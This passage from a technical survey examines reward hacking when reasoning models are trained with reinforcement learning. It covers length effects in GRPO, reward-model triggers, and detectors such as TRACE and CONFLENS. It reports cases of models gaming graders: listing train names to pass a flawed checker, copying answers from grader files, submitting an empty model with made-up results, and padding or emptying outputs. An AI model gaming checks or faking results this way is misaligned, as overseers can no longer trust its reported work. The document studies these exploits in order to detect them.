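| Arunkumar and colleagues, 4B | Features cited in an explanation | To cite needless features | Shrank slightly | Exact score fell | An audit before training |

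The scoring rule usually explains whether outputs grow or shrink. They grew where more text could add reward, as with summed step scores, a length-biased judge or a rubric that mostly lists required content. They shrank where more text could only lower the reward, as when the reward was the lowest step score or the judge accepted empty responses. But some runs don't fit this pattern. The policy trained by Huang and colleagues earned reward from long random strings as well as from single symbols. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of their PRM's scores in a run with an answer key, the policy wrote long, repetitive solutions. A change in length is therefore a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to identify an exploit.

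Hacking doesn't require long reasoning, since a two-word response can earn the full reward. Longer reasoning could plausibly still make hacking easier, but none of the experiments in the table isolates that effect. Isolating it would require training against the same reward model at different output limits.

### More scored steps and more places for a trigger

A longer trace gives a PRM more steps to score, which can raise the reward if it is the sum of the step scores but lower it if it is the lowest step score. Suppose each sound step has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly getting a low score. A sound solution of 10 steps then has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding any wrongly low scores, but one of 100 steps has only a 13 per cent chance. Under the lowest-score rule, longer honest reasoning therefore gets a lower reward on average, which strengthens the incentive to write almost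 nothing.

A longer trace also has more places where a trigger can appear by chance. If a phrase has probability q of appearing in any one sentence, the chance that it appears somewhere in n sentences is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each sentence independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a trigger for a reward model error, the chance that a trace contains at least one is 1 per cent for 10 sentences and 63 per cent for 1,000. In a group of eight responses, the chance of at least one trigger is about 8 per cent with the short traces and nearly 100 per cent with the long ones. Longer traces could therefore make rare triggers exploitable.

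This calculation assumes that the trigger works anywhere in the text, which may not hold for the two-word heading. The heading often opens ordinary solutions, and the judge probably accepted it only because nothing followed. Short traces can also contain very harmful triggers. The arithmetic solutions in Egashira and colleagues' clean runs averaged about 300 tokens, yet rewarding the word "python" left the policy almost unable to add. Their experiments didn't vary trace length, so it is unclear how much length matters for finding a trigger.

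### One advantage for every token

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it reinforces a useless paragraph in an accepted response as much as the step that solved the problem. A long trace can contain many such paragraphs. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this equal credit is the main reason responses grow during reinforcement learning.

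Useless text appears in rejected responses as well as accepted ones. Suppose a group has four accepted and four rejected responses, and two of each contain filler. The filler gets an advantage of +1 twice and −1 twice, which cancels out. Advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so text unrelated to the reward gets noisy updates that don't consistently make it more or less likely. Filler becomes more common if it appears more often in accepted responses than in rejected ones, which a biased reward model can cause, or if the update treats long and short responses differently.

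*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on models of up to a trillion parameters, with responses of up to 64,000 tokens. In a test on the 104-billion-parameter version, the format check required only a pair of tags around the trace. The policy began to append endless garbled text after its answer, and length rose quickly while the reward stayed flat. Requiring the response to stop after a closing answer tag prevented this. Because the added text earned no extra reward, this was drift rather than reward hacking, but a developer who monitored only length could easily have confused the two.

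### Length growth from the loss function

Some of the growth in reasoning traces comes from how the loss weights responses, and would occur even with a perfect reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced it to a division in GRPO. (This is a different team from the one that trained reasoning judges.) Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so a token in response i has the weight

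A_i / |o_i|

where |o_i| is the response's length in tokens. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 when the response has 100 tokens and −0.001 when it has 1,000. For a right response with an advantage of +1, the weights are +0.01 and +0.001. The update therefore discourages long wrong responses less per token than short ones, and most strongly encourages short right ones.

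Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they list. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. They compared the two algorithms on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using MATH problems and a rule-based answer check. Responses got longer as the reward rose under both algorithms, but they kept getting longer after the reward gains slowed only under standard GRPO. On the test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was similar.

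Samineni and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number through arithmetic. Under GRPO, right answers grew slightly longer, while wrong ones first shortened and then grew substantially. When training used only right answers, right and wrong ones stayed similar in length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also predicts from the division by length that training on right answers alone should favour shorter responses and training on wrong answers alone should favour longer ones.

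This suggests that the division causes the growth, rather than equal credit itself. Without the division, a long wrong response would get a larger total penalty than a short one. Part of the growth may also come from problem difficulty, since wrong answers became rarer during training and the remaining ones were probably on harder problems, which take longer to work through. The effect can also be small. *R²PO* (2026) measured responses to 100 GSM8K questions after 100 steps of GRPO and found that wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right ones stayed at 212.

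*Ring-Zero* reports the opposite effect from the same division. With its 104B model, responses grew longer when every token had equal weight and stayed about the same length when the loss was divided by length. Without the division, a 10,000-token response has ten times the influence of a 1,000-token one, which speeds up growth if long responses tend to succeed and slows it if they tend to fail. This may explain the opposite results if long attempts failed more often with the 1.5B model than with the 104B model, but neither paper tests this. The training algorithms also differed in other ways.

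*Ring-Zero* also compares two output limits. Responses were nearly twice as long with a limit of 32,000 tokens as with 16,000, but the reward was only slightly higher. Responses kept growing even on questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt. The developers later fine-tuned the base model on the shortest correct traces, after removing redundant passages. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2 to 88.1 per cent, so much of the removed text was probably unnecessary.

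Length limits can also introduce errors into the reward. A response that reaches the limit before giving its answer earns no reward, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. Gupta and Joshi describe penalties for such responses as a form of reward noise. They report that excluding cut-off responses from the training update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

To find out whether a learned reward is making responses longer, a developer would need a second run that uses the same loss but scores answers against an answer key instead of with the reward model. If responses lengthen equally in both runs, the reward model is probably not the cause.

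### Inputs unlike the reward model's training data

A reward model may not have been trained on traces as long as 30,000 tokens, so its scores for them could depend on superficial features. This may have affected DeepSeek's safety reward model, which scored whole traces, and MiniMax's judge, which showed length bias during training despite offline checks.

There is good evidence that reward models become less reliable as a policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that correctly rejected 68 per cent of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a strong one. They also cite a fixed PRM that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. But stronger policies write more convincing mistakes as well as longer traces, so these results can't be attributed to length.

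Reward models also misjudge responses far shorter than those in their training data. A reward model trained on real attempts at a question has seen few responses that consist only of a heading or a single symbol, and policies exploited both. Unfamiliarity seems to cause these errors, and length is only one way for a response to be unfamiliar. Researchers could test the effect of length directly by inserting increasing amounts of neutral text into solutions of known quality and measuring how often the reward model misjudges them.

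### Room to reason about the grader

With a longer trace, a model could also work out how a grader checks its response and look for an easy way to pass. The best evidence comes from two studies in which programs grade the tasks, and neither study involves a learned reward model.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a general rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the rule sorted the listed trains correctly, so a model could also pass by naming every eastbound train. To detect this shortcut, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same output again, because a list of the old names would then fail while a general rule would still work.

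They ran GPT-5-mini on 1,000 tasks at three levels of reasoning effort. The accuracy figures here are averages over four equally large groups of tasks:

| Effort | Tokens used (millions) | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 55% | 0 |
| Medium | 4.9 | 68% | 32 |
| High | 13.1 | 80% | 84 |

(The paper's counts by difficulty add up to 83 shortcuts at high effort.) With more reasoning, the model solved more tasks honestly. But among the tasks it didn't solve honestly, the share where it used a shortcut rose from zero to about 10 per cent and then 40 per cent. Helff and colleagues suggest that the model uses some of the extra computation to find ways to exploit the checker. It may also have tested its candidate rules more thoroughly, found that none worked, and fallen back on a list. The researchers had no access to the traces, so they couldn't distinguish between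 these explanations.

Comparisons between models give less support to the idea that longer reasoning causes shortcuts. OLMo-3 32B used 16.0 million tokens and took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used 14.6 million tokens and took 13 shortcuts. GPT-5 took 4 with 9.4 million tokens, and the smaller GPT-5 nano took 368 with 6.2 million. Training and ability evidently matter more than the number of tokens.

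Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7B OLMo-3 model. They rewarded one using the flawed checker, and its score on that checker began to rise above its score on renamed trains at about step 250. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. They rewarded the other using the check with renamed trains, and its gap stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the flawed check caused the shortcuts, but it provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning length because the two copies otherwise had the same training setup.

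Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models as agents that use files and software tools. Exploits included copying answers from the grader's files and inventing intermediate results. The exploit rate was low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. These are steps in a task, not tokens in a reasoning trace. Thaman attributes the jump to hidden grading criteria, such as performance on unseen data, which the grader first used at the fifth step. Each model had only five chains of each length, so one exploited chain changes a model's rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

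The hard versions of the tasks took more work to solve honestly than the standard versions but offered the same opportunities to cheat. The median number of tool calls in successful honest attempts rose from 12 to 23, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3. Models therefore seem more likely to take a shortcut when it saves more work. Longer reasoning could make an honest solution possible or a shortcut easier to find, so it could either lower or raise exploit rates.

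Some traces contain explicit reasoning about the grader. In one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked its submission and inferred that the script never loaded the trained model. It then submitted an empty model file with made-up results. A policy trained against a learned judge usually has no script to read, so it has to discover the judge's errors through trial and reward. It can do this without a reasoning trace, as the policies that misled two judges with invented rules answered without reasoning first.

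### Measuring how early a trace earns the reward

A policy can also hide an exploit behind a trace that looks sound. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, propose a test called TRACE, which measures how much of the trace the policy needs in order to earn the reward. (This team is separate from the other Wang teams.) They cut the trace at several points, force the model to answer at each one and estimate the expected reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of expected reward against the share of the trace kept. Two illustrative traces show the difference:

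| Trace | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Exploit | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

A policy that relies on an exploit can earn the reward almost immediately, while a genuine derivation becomes useful only near its end. TRACE flags a response as hacking if its score is higher than the policy's average score before training.

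Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with planted loopholes. In one, the check accepted any negative number as an answer to a maths problem, so the policy wrote an ordinary derivation and then put a minus sign before the result. In another, the problem's ID number was the correct answer. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are exploits with the share of exploits found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. With the ID loophole and a 3B policy, TRACE scored close to 1.0, and a 72B model that read the trace scored about 0.7. When the coding prompts openly included a solution, TRACE scored 0.6 and a 32B monitor scored below 0.1. Trace length and KL divergence changed similarly in hacked and honest runs, so neither was useful for detecting the exploit.

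Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested TRACE again on other planted loopholes. They compared it with GPT-4o as a trace reader and with their own method, CONFLENS. Instead of calculating rewards, CONFLENS measures how concentrated the model's probabilities over possible answers become as the trace continues, so it needs no access to the check. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B:

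| Loophole | GPT-4o reading the trace | TRACE | CONFLENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, answer hidden in the prompt | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Maths, check accepts multiples of 5 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Code, solution in the prompt | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Code, check accepts anything containing "2" | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

TRACE again worked well in maths and less well in code. It was also slower than CONFLENS, taking about 3.8 seconds in the maths test compared with 0.35, because it generates several answers at each cut.

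All these loopholes are fixed rules or leaked answers, and TRACE might miss many exploits of learned reward models. A policy that pads its solution under a summed reward earns that reward gradually, so its curve would be close to a straight line, with an area of about one half, and might not stand out. A response such as "Thank you." has no trace to cut. Wang and colleagues had this problem when a 1.5B coding policy stopped writing traces, and they left that policy out of the comparison. Honest models can also trigger false alarms when they keep writing long after they have solved an easy problem. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting for this with questions that have no loophole.

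### Rewards that do not read the trace

If the reward model reads only the final answer, extra steps and trigger phrases in the trace can't raise the score directly. The reward model also doesn't have to judge very long inputs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says its automated graders don't see the trace. DeepSeek made a similar choice for its helpfulness reward model.

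This reduces the opportunities for exploitation but doesn't eliminate them. Programming performance still fell as DeepSeek's helpfulness reward rose, and the flawed train checker could be exploited through the final rule alone. The policy can still use a hidden trace to plan an exploit in its answer. Hiding the trace also prevents a reward model from giving credit for a nearly correct solution or detecting a right answer that follows from wrong steps. This drawback is greatest on problems the policy almost never solves, where step scores sometimes helped most.

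Developers can keep the trace out of the reward and still use it for monitoring. Penalising suspicious traces can teach a policy to conceal its exploits, and Wang and colleagues expect a penalty on TRACE scores to do the same. Monitoring without a penalty avoids that incentive but still misses some exploits. In Thaman's benchmark, 28 per cent of exploits by models with visible traces came with no explicit rationale.
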